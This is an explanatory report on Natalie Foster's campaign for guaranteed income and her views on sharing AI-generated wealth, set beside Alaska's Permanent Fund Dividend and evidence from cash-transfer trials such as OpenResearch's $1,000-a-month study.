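# Natalie Foster on public stakes and shared dividends from AI-generated wealth

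## Who Natalie Foster is and what she means by a guarantee

Artificial intelligence may bring great wealth to a small number of companies and their shareholders, and Americans are arguing over who should own those gains. Natalie Foster, an American organiser and writer, believes the public should have a share. She co-founded the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for cash payments to families and against concentrated corporate power. Her position comes from a broader belief that the government should guarantee everyone a minimum of economic security, and that wealth the public owns in common is one way to provide it.

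Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) found support for public ownership of shares in AI companies among both progressive Democrats and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. By then, Foster had worked on economic security for about a decade, mostly without reference to AI, and that work helps explain her view of AI wealth.

### From digital organising to cash payments

Foster began in online political organising. She built the first digital department at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and was deputy organising director of MoveOn, which mobilises progressive voters online. According to her Aspen Institute biography, she was also digital director of the Democratic National Committee and of Organizing for America, which kept Barack Obama's campaign volunteers at work after the 2008 election. She then founded Rebuild the Dream, a platform for economic campaigns, with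 Van Jones, a former Obama adviser.

Foster co-founded Peers.org in 2013 to support people who work in the sharing and on-demand economy, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's profile *Natalie Foster*. These gig workers find jobs such as driving or cleaning through apps, and usually have no employer to provide health insurance or sick pay. Maureen Conway, who runs the Aspen Institute's Economic Opportunities Program, met Foster in 2014. In the Aspen Institute's *The Guarantee* (2024), the transcript of a public talk, Conway recalled that Foster was already interested in portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs. A cash payment from the government goes further because it does not depend on having a job.

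Foster launched the Economic Security Project in 2016 with the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes and the organiser Dorian Warren. More than 100 entrepreneurs, activists, researchers and philanthropists signed on to promote direct cash payments, according to Economic Security Project's *Timeline*. Part of the early aim was to learn how a basic income might work in the United States and what political route could lead there, according to Milken Institute's *Chris Hughes*.

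A guaranteed income is regular cash that the government pays with no conditions on its use, often to a chosen group such as low-income families. A universal basic income (UBI) is a guaranteed income that goes to everyone in equal amounts. Supporters of UBI object to targeting because a means-tested benefit shrinks as the recipient's situation improves, a case Lee Seng Kiat made in November 2026 on the *Opinion* page of the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). For Foster, the certainty of the payment matters more than its universality. She told her Aspen audience that targeting by income or parenthood "is okay" so long as the money arrives every month with no strings attached, and she described this as one of the ways her thinking had shifted.

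The organisation's first large project was a trial in Stockton, California, where Mayor Michael Tubbs gave 125 families $500 a month. A separate programme in Jackson, Mississippi, the Magnolia Mother's Trust under Aisha Nyandoro, began paying $1,000 a month to 20 Black mothers in December 2018. Others copied them, and Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 such pilots over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia.

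A second line of work began in 2019, when Hughes publicly called for the break-up of Facebook and the organisation set up a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund. The fund targets concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the sales, infrastructure or power to set terms. The group was therefore working on both household income and corporate power well before it turned to AI, and a policy that helps with one may not help with the other.

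In August 2026 Economic Security Project's *Board of Directors* page listed Foster as "Board Member and Co-founder", with Hughes as chair of the board and Taylor Jo Isenberg as executive director. Many biographies call her president, including an author's note from September 2025 and Nonprofit Quarterly's undated *Natalie Foster*. She appears to have given up the presidency between September 2025 and August 2026. She has also been a senior fellow at the Aspen Institute's Future of Work Initiative, a role that Foster (2025) still listed on her Bluesky profile in November 2025.

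### The argument of *The Guarantee*

Foster's book *The Guarantee: Inside the Fight for America's Next Economy* came out in 2024. It discusses a question the economist Darrick Hamilton likes to ask rooms of other economists, which is what the economy is for. Foster shares his answer, human flourishing. In Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Natalie Foster*, an interview about the book, she said that for 45 years American policy had been based on complete trust in markets and none in government, while individuals fended for themselves. She wants to replace this with a "guarantee economy", in which the government makes sure everyone's basic needs are met and leaves people free to rise as far above that floor as they can.

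Much of her case rests on guarantees that already exist. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly. Courts enforce contracts. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. Foster counts these as public guarantees to business and asks why workers and their families should not have guarantees too. She made the comparison again in April 2026, telling a policy forum in Michigan that the country had built an "elaborate, sophisticated architecture of guarantees" for capital, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan League for Public Policy Forum examines how inequality breeds gaps* (2026).

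The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks guarantees are foreign to a market economy, but it is less useful on the question of cost. Limited liability is a legal rule that requires little public money, whereas a guaranteed home or income needs funding every year. When Michael Linden of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth asked how the country would pay, Foster said that the "should" comes before the "how", then proposed a small tax on high-frequency share trading and higher taxes on the very rich and large corporations. By her count, 23 of the largest corporations had paid no tax over five years while making $130 billion in profit.

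She also rejects the idea that more security means less growth. She describes guarantees as a trampoline, an image she borrows from the venture capitalist Roy Bahat, because people with some security can risk starting a business or looking for a better job. Her evidence is that new business formation rose 24 percent during the pandemic, after decades of decline, while the government was sending households cash. That fits her view, but the same period brought mass layoffs and a rapid shift to online trade, either of which could also have led people to start businesses.

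The book covers seven guarantees, which KQED's *Natalie Foster's 'The Guarantee' Imagines An America Where Government Ensures Economic Stability* also lists. With Foster's own examples and glosses where she has given them, they are:

- housing, as in Montgomery County, Maryland, where the housing authority has built more than 1,000 homes that stay off the speculative market
- health care, including wider access to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes
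- a college education, which she wants students to finish without debt
- dignified work, so that one job is enough to pay for food and rent
- family care, as in Washington State's long-term care insurance, to which workers contribute through small deductions from their pay
- an inheritance
- an income floor, meaning a level of income below which policy lets no one fall

Foster does not present the list as complete. She told the Aspen audience that she chose these seven because she had found real political progress on each, so the list reflects where campaigns had gained ground more than any theory of human needs. When asked which mattered most, she said housing.

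### An inheritance and an income floor

The first five guarantees provide services, homes and jobs. The last two provide money and are the most directly relevant to AI wealth.

An income floor gives people regular cash for expenses such as rent or a car repair, while an inheritance gives them capital to put into something that lasts, such as a home, a degree or a business. Foster's example is the baby bond, a savings account that the government opens and funds when a child is born and that the child can use from the age of 18. Foster (2025), in *How an Inclusive Economy Supports Healthy Families*, called it a form of guaranteed inheritance, something wealthier families take for granted. If the government deposited $5,000 at birth and the account grew by 5 percent a year, it would hold about $12,000 on the child's eighteenth birthday, more than half of it from investment growth.

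Some states now run such schemes, and Foster writes that research shows they narrow the wealth gap between Black and white households. The schemes are young, so that research must rest largely on projections, and the effect depends heavily on the size of the accounts. Foster puts the average wealth of white families in 2022 at about $1.4 million, roughly six times the average for Black and Brown families. An account of $12,000 would barely change that ratio, though it could make a big difference to an 18-year-old who would otherwise start with nothing.

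The two guarantees complement each other, because monthly cash rarely builds into wealth and a baby bond does nothing for parents during the 18 years before it pays out. Both give money to individuals, though, and neither makes the public the owner of a company or a fund. A public share of AI wealth would therefore need something more than the book's seven guarantees.

### What Foster took from the pandemic payments

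Foster says people used to laugh at her when she proposed a guaranteed income. Then, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress sent stimulus cheques to households, enlarged unemployment insurance and raised the Child Tax Credit to up to $3,600 per child. Parents received part of that credit as monthly payments for six months in 2021. Foster sees those payments as a guaranteed income for families with children, and as proof that a national guaranteed income is workable, because the tax authority began sending the money soon after the law passed.

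Foster's theory of how this came about draws on Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, who wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas already lying around. In her account, the Stockton and Jackson trials made monthly cash one of those ideas, press coverage and imitation in other cities made it respectable, and lawmakers adopted it when the emergency came. The order of events supports her account but cannot show how much the trials influenced Congress, which had other reasons to send money quickly.

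Foster wrote in 2025 that child poverty fell by 50 percent while the larger credit was in place, but the introduction to her interview in Capital & Main's *Reimagining Economic Possibilities After the Pandemic* credits the expansion with a cut of 30 percent. The credit may not have caused the whole fall that Foster described, because stimulus cheques and unemployment insurance were reaching many of the same families. She told Linden that all three policies contributed to the record low in overall poverty.

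Congress let the expansion lapse, which is a difficulty for her argument. When Linden raised this, Foster answered "Yet, Michael, yet", and pointed to the states. Her organisation counts 18 that passed tax credits of this kind in 2023. But by May 2024 four states had barred their cities from spending public money on guaranteed income pilots. Foster saw the bans as a sign that opponents now took the idea seriously. She told Capital & Main that parents had needed time to believe in the payments and were only starting to count on them when they stopped. If she is right about that, a payment has to last for some years before it has enough defenders to survive, and emergency measures seldom last that long.

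### Paying from taxes and paying from a fund

This is one reason a fund appeals to people who want lasting payments. A sovereign wealth fund is any investment fund that a state owns. A social wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to the population as cash or services. A public stake is shares or a claim on profits held on the public's behalf, and a social wealth fund is one way to hold it.

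A dividend is usually the part of a company's profit that it pays to its shareholders. Campaigners also use the word for cash that residents receive because they own something in common. The American model is the Permanent Fund Dividend, which Alaska pays its residents each year from the state's oil-financed fund. An AI dividend would pay the public cash from the wealth that AI produces. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026), a brief from Foster's organisation, traces the idea to Alaska and treats it separately from an income floor for workers who lose their jobs.

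A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of financing differ. Suppose a state with one million residents wants to pay each of them $1,000 a year, which would cost $1 billion annually. It could raise that amount in taxes every year and hand it out. Payments could start at once and would stay at $1,000 as long as legislators kept voting for them, but the state would acquire no assets.

Or the state could pay the same amount from a fund. If the fund earns 4 percent a year, it needs $25 billion. A state that saved the same $1 billion in tax each year and reinvested the returns would take about 18 years to reach that amount, and residents would receive nothing in the meantime. After that, the payments would need no new tax, but they would vary with the fund's returns. If the state paid out only what the fund earned, each resident would get $500 in a year with a 2 percent return.

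A gift of shares from AI companies would remove the 18-year wait but create other problems. Companies that lose money usually pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise cash. Someone would also have to decide whether the fund should vote its shares, which the 2026 proposals left open, according to Fortune. A tax-financed payment avoids that question because the public holds no shares.

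Foster has spoken well of both methods. The revenue ideas she gave Linden were all taxes, but in the same year she told Capital & Main that Alaska's fund, as commonly owned wealth that benefits everyone, was "a really good model" for an American social floor. She also noted that the Alaskan cheque varies each year with the fund's performance. An income floor has to hold in bad years too, so such a dividend would need tax money or a reserve behind it before anyone could rely on it.

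## Foster's case for sharing the wealth from AI

When Foster praised Alaska's fund in 2024, she was discussing a national social floor and did not mention AI. Her remarks on AI come from other conversations, and most are only a sentence or two long. Together they make a case for giving households cash and setting tougher rules for technology companies. She has said much less about public ownership of the AI industry.

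### What she has said about AI

In 2021 Foster played down AI as a reason to give people money. Part of the UBI debate had started from the fear that automation would eliminate jobs, but on the Denizen podcast episode *Guaranteed Income with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren*, she said "you don't need to predicate this on a future concern". She argued that the existing economy was reason enough, because nearly 40 percent of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency. She did list automation, along with fires, droughts and viruses, as a shock that a monthly cheque would help people get through.

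In her May 2024 talk at the Aspen Institute, Foster said the country stood on "this precipice of the age of AI", which made it more important than ever to build an economy that supports human flourishing and gives workers stability. On the 2024 Pitchfork Economics episode *The Guarantee with Natalie Foster*, she called care work "future-proof against AI" because people will always want caregivers for their loved ones. Steady demand would not necessarily raise caregivers' pay, and Foster told Capital & Main that wages in the field still had to improve.

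Her fullest remarks on AI in print appeared in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (July 2025). The magazine was sceptical of technology executives who offer UBI as the remedy for jobs their products may eliminate. One of them was Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize, a start-up whose founders want to automate the entire workforce within 30 years. The article argued that even if AI makes a society rich, nobody gets a basic income until a government enacts one.

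Foster also said that "a few powerful tech companies" were shaping the future of AI, and that these same companies had concentrated their power and wealth since the internet boom. She said their size had let them "move forward with no regulation", so the country needed both social policy and "the policy needed to deal with these concentrated markets".

Foster wants both cash support and stronger competition rules because neither can replace the other. Cash helps a worker whose employer has cut her hours, but it gives her no say in what an AI company builds or charges. Stronger competition rules may lower prices and let new companies in, but they would not give her money for rent. Foster again described an income floor as a trampoline, and said that deep economic uncertainty is "what the future holds without bold policy interventions".

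In 2026 AI and inequality were also among the topics of her interview with May Boeve on the podcast *How We Build This*.

### How far she endorses a public fund

The New Republic also printed a call for everyone to have an "ownership stake" in AI, but it came from Michael Tubbs, the former mayor of Stockton, not Foster. He said AI's value comes from "all of our data, all of our experiences", and that the people it harms must own part of it too. Similarly, it was Dorian Warren who spoke of a "solidarity dividend" on the Denizen podcast and compared it with Alaska's dividend. He took the phrase from the writer Heather McGhee.

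Foster has been interested in Alaska since the beginning of her organisation, when she and her colleagues travelled there to study the dividend. In 2017 the Economic Security Project called it "a working model for a base income in the United States". Part of its appeal for Foster is that it lasts. She told Capital & Main that the fund had survived under both Republicans and Democrats, unlike the enlarged Child Tax Credit.

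Foster has endorsed a model, but she appears never to have backed a particular fund for AI wealth, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to transfer company shares to the public or the public wealth fund that OpenAI has suggested. When interviewers ask how to pay for guarantees, she talks about taxes.

Nick Hanauer, a host of Pitchfork Economics, pressed her on this. He calculated that $10,000 a year for 300 million people would cost $3 trillion, and said the entire income of the top 1 percent was only "a couple of trillion dollars". Foster replied that the debt was a choice, and pointed to the 2017 tax cuts, which were about to expire.

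A fund would not reduce the cost. It would need $75 trillion in assets to pay out $3 trillion a year from a 4 percent return. Even paying each person $1,000 a year would require $7.5 trillion in assets. Unless AI companies become far more valuable than any industry has been, an AI dividend could add to an income floor but not provide one.

### The argument step by step

Foster has not published a full argument for an AI dividend, but it is possible to build a fairly strong one from what she has said, drawing on others' work at a few points.

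Foster's case begins with the claim that most of the income from AI will go to the people who own it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The New Republic that this was likely. Foster herself makes a similar claim, that a few companies already hold great power and wealth. The scale of investment supports her. West (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion during the year, which few competitors can match. But West also cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that amount in cash, so there may be less to share than campaigners expect, at least for some years.

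The second step in the argument is that ownership is concentrated. Foster has said this about wealth in general, and this report extends it to shares in AI companies. On Pitchfork Economics she described household finances as a stool with three legs: wages, other income such as tax credits, and wealth, which she thought was probably the most important. She said higher wages and cash payments do not address the core of the wealth gap. Many workers own a little of the AI industry through their pension funds, but Foster said in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Building a Guarantee Economy* that a quarter of Americans have saved nothing for retirement.

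The next claim is that wages may stop spreading the gains from AI. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, explains that paid work has been the main way people get purchasing power. If automation weakens that link, households spend less and businesses lose customers even as the economy can produce more. Chao, in her brief for Foster's organisation, adds that companies might automate too much because the American tax code rewards investment in robots and software over investment in people, a finding she cites from the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. Foster has complained for years that economic policy favours corporations over ordinary people, but this forecast about AI and wages comes from others.

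The conclusion is that the public needs a share of the wealth as well as rules for the market. Foster has called for such rules when speaking about AI, and for commonly owned wealth when speaking about Alaska. Combining the two is again a reconstruction, though it stays fairly close to her views.

The argument still needs a reason why the public is owed a share, and that reason affects who gets paid. If companies owe money for data, the people whose writing or pictures trained the models have the largest claim, including many who live abroad. If companies owe money for harm, it should go to workers who lose their jobs. Neither reason easily justifies an equal payment to every resident, like Alaska's.

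Foster's more general reasoning fits an equal payment better. She wants a floor for everyone "regardless of race, religion or zip code", and she thinks democracy depends on it. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that people who work several jobs have little time for politics, so they get less of the economy's gains and trust the system less. She said the world would not be facing a rise in authoritarianism if the gains were more widely shared. She offered little evidence for this large claim, but it gives every citizen a reason to want a share, including those whose jobs are safe.

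### What her organisation proposes

In her April 2026 brief, Chao is cautious about AI dividends. She calls them "preliminary proposals" that could compensate people for the use of their data, and says they raise important debates. She discusses them under tax reform, near corporate and wealth taxes, but does not suggest how large a dividend should be or who would run it. She writes that all the ideas in the brief need more analysis and experimentation.

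For people who lose their jobs, Chao suggests an income floor, health insurance that does not depend on an employer, and better access to unemployment insurance, for which most unemployed workers may never apply. She cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers are highly exposed to AI and would struggle to find new work. But she warns that cash "shouldn't be used as a justification for labor displacement" and should not replace consulting workers about how employers use AI. The warning is sensible, given that founders like Besiroglu are promising a basic income to the people they hope to automate out of work.

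Chao is more specific than Foster about markets. A handful of companies supply the cloud services, computing power and chips behind most AI products, and some also sell their own AI products, so a start-up may depend on a competitor for its computing power. Chao would require infrastructure companies to offer similar customers equal terms, and would make it easier to move data between services. She also supports public computing. This part of her brief includes a "national investment fund", but the fund would be used to give researchers and small businesses access to computing power and data, not to pay a dividend.

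Some of this is already law in California. SB 53, passed in 2025, regulates the companies that develop the most advanced AI and establishes CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. So Foster's complaint about "no regulation" was soon out of date in her own state. The organisation's California arm, Economic Security California Action, co-sponsored the law, according to Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026). The group has since sponsored the BASED Act, a bill to stop companies from favouring their own products on their sites. After OpenAI published a policy framework that included a public wealth fund, the group's director, Teri Olle, told Politico that she had not yet seen the company contribute to the kinds of policies it was suggesting.

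Three weeks after the brief, executive director Taylor Jo Isenberg set out priorities in Economic Security Project's *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026). She listed cash for people between jobs, stronger antitrust laws and tax reform as "no-regret" ideas, worth doing however AI develops. She suggested exploring the AI dividend as part of tax reform. Foster's colleagues thus put her two main themes, household cash and market power, ahead of any plan for a public stake.

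### Whether the case depends on mass job loss

Much of the debate about AI and cash payments begins with unemployment. Mureithi reports that Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "universal high income" in case many people lose their jobs. According to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026), the British minister Jason Stockwood called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI.

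Chris Hughes, who chairs Foster's organisation, does not expect work to disappear. In February 2026 he took the "No" side in Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?*, alongside Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI company Humane Intelligence. They argued against the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson.

If Hughes is right about work, that doesn't weaken the case for sharing AI wealth. Suppose an industry earns $100 billion a year and pays $60 billion of it in wages. AI then raises its income to $130 billion, while employment and wages stay the same. The workers' share falls from 60 percent to 46 percent, and the owners receive the whole gain. This is why in 2021 Foster could argue for cash payments without predicting mass unemployment.

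Evidence from 2026 shows little sign of mass job loss from AI so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Young people may be having a harder time starting their careers, but the cause is still uncertain.

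The future could be worse. Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that AI would likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of displacement doesn't justify waiting to help workers.

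Job loss matters more to the choice of policy. If AI displaced one worker in ten, an equal dividend would send at least 90 percent of its money to people who had not lost a job to AI. A $1,000 dividend would replace only 2 percent of a lost $50,000 salary. Unemployment insurance or a targeted income floor would help displaced workers much more. A dividend makes more sense as an answer to concentrated ownership, which is a problem even if nearly everyone keeps working.

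### Political will

Foster told The New Republic, "We have the blueprints for how to do it," and said the remaining obstacle was politics. In her view, voters needed to elect people with a bold plan for the cost of living and then hold them to it. She has a point about monthly cash, because the government has already sent it to millions of families. But an AI dividend has no comparable blueprint, as Chao's brief shows.

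Public opinion seems more favourable than Foster's remark might suggest. Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, reported on a survey in which most Americans supported making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, cites polling suggesting that most American workers support some kind of AI fund or dividend. But it is easy to support such a plan in a survey, before anyone has debated who would run the fund or how it would affect pensions that hold the same shares.

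Popularity was also not enough to preserve an earlier policy that Foster supported. On the Denizen podcast in 2021, she said that 92 percent of American parents were receiving the enlarged Child Tax Credit and hoped that one more year would make it very hard to take away, but the enlarged credit was not extended for another year.

Hanauer said that even if 85 percent of people used a guarantee well, anger at the other 15 percent could destroy support for it. His co-host replied that Americans had gone back to work quickly after the pandemic payments. An AI dividend might provoke less anger, since everyone would receive it as an owner and nobody would have to prove need. That could make it politically easier to defend than a payment to displaced workers, even though they need the money more.

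## What Alaska's dividend and cash trials show

No government pays an AI dividend yet, so evidence on how one might work comes from older programs. Alaska has paid residents from a public fund since 1982, which makes it more useful for judging how such a fund survives politically. Researchers have also given larger sums to low-income Americans in trials, which are more useful for judging what people do with enough money to change their lives.

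### How Alaska turns oil into a yearly payment

In the 1970s, oil companies paid Alaska for leases to explore and drill, and the legislature spent all $900 million of the first lease money within a few years. Much more money was expected once the Trans-Alaska Pipeline opened. Many Alaskans wanted to save part of it, but the state constitution did not allow dedicated funds. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *FAQs & Helpful Information*, Governor Jay Hammond proposed an amendment, and voters approved it in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518.

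The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties, and some related income, into a permanent fund. A later law raised the share to 50 percent for newer leases. Royalties are what an owner charges for the use of property, and Alaska receives them because it owns the oil under state land. The first deposit was only $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

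The fund has two parts. The principal holds the royalties, and under the constitution the state may only invest it. The earnings reserve holds the income from those investments, such as share dividends, interest, rent and the profit on assets the fund has sold. Legislators can spend the earnings reserve by a simple majority vote. They are also supposed to move some of it into the principal each year to offset inflation.

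Since 2018 a law has limited the state's yearly draw to 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*, that average is $79.9 billion for fiscal 2027, which gives a draw of $4.0 billion. Averaging protects the budget from sudden market falls. If the fund's value were 20 percent lower in one of the five years, the draw would shrink by only about 4 percent.

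The fund was worth $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). It received $535 million in royalties and paid out $3.8 billion that fiscal year, so it now depends far more on its investments than on new oil money.

Part of the draw goes to residents as the Permanent Fund Dividend. Every eligible Alaskan, including children, gets the same amount. The dividend was $1,000 in both 2025 and 2026. The 2026 payment also included $200 in energy relief, which KSTK (2026) attributed to higher oil revenue during the war between the United States and Iran. Nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

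Alaska's first dividend, in 1982, and its 2025 dividend were both $1,000, but prices more than tripled in between. Sorrell (2025) reported in *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* that the 2025 payment was the lowest in the programme's history when adjusted for inflation.

### Why Alaskans fight over the dividend every year

Until 2018 the fund's earnings went mainly to dividends. Then, with oil revenue down, the legislature also began using them to fund the state government. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and money drawn from the fund now provides more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue. Larger dividends therefore leave legislators less to spend on schools and other services.

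State law still contains an older formula, based on the fund's income over five years, that would produce a much larger payment. Legislators have ignored it for years, and they can because the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs their approval each year, like other spending.

In the 2026 budget, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,650 under the formula, which would have left a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500, the Senate cut that to $1,000, and negotiators added the energy payment, according to the Juneau Independent. The House passed the final budget by 21 votes to 19, the Miami Herald reported. The House's Republican minority wanted a dividend set by the formula, while the majority coalition preferred to spend more on state services, according to News From The States (2026).

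The Juneau Independent put the cost of a $1,000 dividend at $674 million and the cost of the governor's version at $2.4 billion. A $1,000 dividend takes about a sixth of the draw, and the government gets the rest.

Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting the dividend to fund government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. The arithmetic supports him, since cutting each dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income. An income tax could raise the same money with less harm to poorer families. But those families also use the services that the draw pays for, so whether they lose overall depends on what the state would otherwise cut.

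Foster says the fund has survived under both parties, but the dividend has lost more than two-thirds of its original purchasing power. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but does not mention a dividend. If Congress set up a national fund on the same terms, it would face the same pressure to spend the income on other things.

Even the savings are not entirely safe. In fiscal 2026, the legislature made no transfer to protect the principal from inflation, which the corporation estimated would cost $1.5 billion. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* explains that the fund has to earn 5 percent plus inflation over the long run to sustain a 5 percent draw. The fund earned 5.18 percent in fiscal 2023, which was not enough, and 12.42 percent in fiscal 2026, which was more than enough. The fund's trustees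 want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and limit the draw permanently.

### What the dividend has done to work and poverty

The dividend's effects are hard to measure because every eligible Alaskan gets it, leaving no one to compare them with. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, an average of other states weighted to resemble Alaska before 1982. If the two later diverged, the dividend was a likely cause.

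They followed the comparison through 2014 and found no effect on the share of people in work. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. They suggest that some people may work less when they get money, but residents also spend their dividends at local businesses, which then hire more staff.

This is some of the best evidence on a permanent payment to everyone, because Alaskans know that another dividend is coming and the money reaches the whole economy. But nobody can live on $1,000 or $2,000 a year, so few people would be tempted to quit a job over such a small payment. Alaska also had an oil boom around the time the dividend began, and the data cover only a few years before then. A synthetic state can correct for that only if the states in the mix would have followed the same path as Alaska without the dividend.

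In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend kept between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. They compared families' incomes with and without the payment. This assumes that people would earn the same without the dividend, which seems reasonable given what Jones and Marinescu found. Berman later found that the effect was large among Indigenous people in rural Alaska but was shrinking over time. A national dividend of the same size should also lift some families just above the line, but it would do little for families far below it.

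### A trial of $1,000 a month

The nonprofit OpenResearch, funded in part by OpenAI head Sam Altman, tested a much larger payment. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering surveys. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the federal poverty line. Researchers assigned them to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups should come from the money.

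Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that people who got the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the comparison group. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, so an extra $11,400 a year in cash raised a recipient's income by about $9,900.

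Participants spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant overall increase in education, although younger participants may have studied more. These results count against Foster's image of cash as a trampoline, at least for the average recipient over three years.

Recipients also spent about $310 more a month than the comparison group, with the largest increases going to food, rent and transport, and they gave more help to other people. The reporter Eli Tan described a similar case in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), from a separate, Google-funded pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area. A mother who received about $1,300 a month used it to support her toddler, and took in her own mother and sister after her grandfather died. Stress and food shortages eased early in the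 OpenResearch trial, but the improvement faded.

Because the trial gave $1,000 a month to only a few people in a large economy, it cannot show what happens to wages, rents or hiring when everyone gets the money. It also did not raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments. Participants knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent payment of the same size might reduce work more.

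### Whether cash breeds dependence

Critics say a guaranteed payment weakens the incentive to work and leaves people relying on the state. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), Corinth and Joshua Bandoch argue that a UBI would discourage employment, add trillions to federal spending and hold back the people it is meant to help. They would rather the government support work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

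The evidence is against the claim that payments create dependence in the sense that people stop working. Almost all of the OpenResearch recipients who would have worked anyway still did, and Alaska's smaller payment had no measurable effect on employment. The critics are right, though, that large payments create a weaker form of dependence, in which people work somewhat less. The loss of 1.3 hours a week is about eight working days a year, and a national programme would have to cover the lost tax revenue.

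The effects of a dividend also depend on how the government raises the money. A higher tax on wages would give people another reason to work less, on top of the payment itself. Income from a public fund would not have that effect, and a tax on unusually large AI profits would not have it directly. The source of the money also affects inflation. A payment financed by borrowing adds to total spending, while one financed by taxes or investment income mostly moves spending from some people to others. A trial with 1,000 recipients is too small to test this.

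Foster's organisation, Economic Security Project, draws a different lesson from the trials, arguing that cash has its largest effects when people are going through a change, such as a birth, a layoff or release from prison. Among young parents in Baltimore, cash more than doubled applications to education or training. Among people who had recently left prison, it cut parole violations by 41 percent. In Shreveport, Louisiana, household income rose only briefly, but parents worked less overtime and spent more time with their children.

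The Shreveport result can support either side. An economist may count the overtime given up as lost output, while a parent may think giving it up was the best use of the money. The larger claim about transitions is plausible, but an advocacy group picked these examples from more than 250 pilots, and some striking results are bound to turn up by chance among that many. If the claim is right, it is another reason to prefer targeted help to an equal dividend.

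Another reply applies only to AI. In Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), Jay Chaudhary says it makes little sense to blame people for not working when there is no work to do. That would be a good answer in an economy with few jobs, but it is a weak one now, when most people who want work can find it.

### Who owns the oil, and who owns AI

Alaska could start its fund by charging companies for the oil because the state owned it. But private AI companies own the models they build, so to start a similar fund, the public would have to buy a share, tax the companies, or persuade them to give something up.

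Oil is also easier to charge for than AI. A company can't move an oil field to another state, and it owes a royalty when it sells oil even if it makes no profit that year. An AI company can move some of its work abroad, and a claim on its profits pays nothing until it makes a profit, which could take years, as the earlier figures on AI investment suggest.

Alaska invests oil royalties around the world in shares, bonds, property and other assets, so a bad decade for oil does not ruin the fund. A fund made up of AI company shares would tie the public's savings to the same industry whose gains it is meant to share. Selling some of those shares to buy other assets would reduce the risk, but also the public's share of AI wealth.

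The size of Alaska's fund also weakens the comparison. The fund holds about $150,000 for each person who receives a dividend. Matching that for roughly 340 million Americans would require about $50 trillion.

None of this means the public has no claim on AI wealth. It means that the claim needs a different basis from Alaska's.

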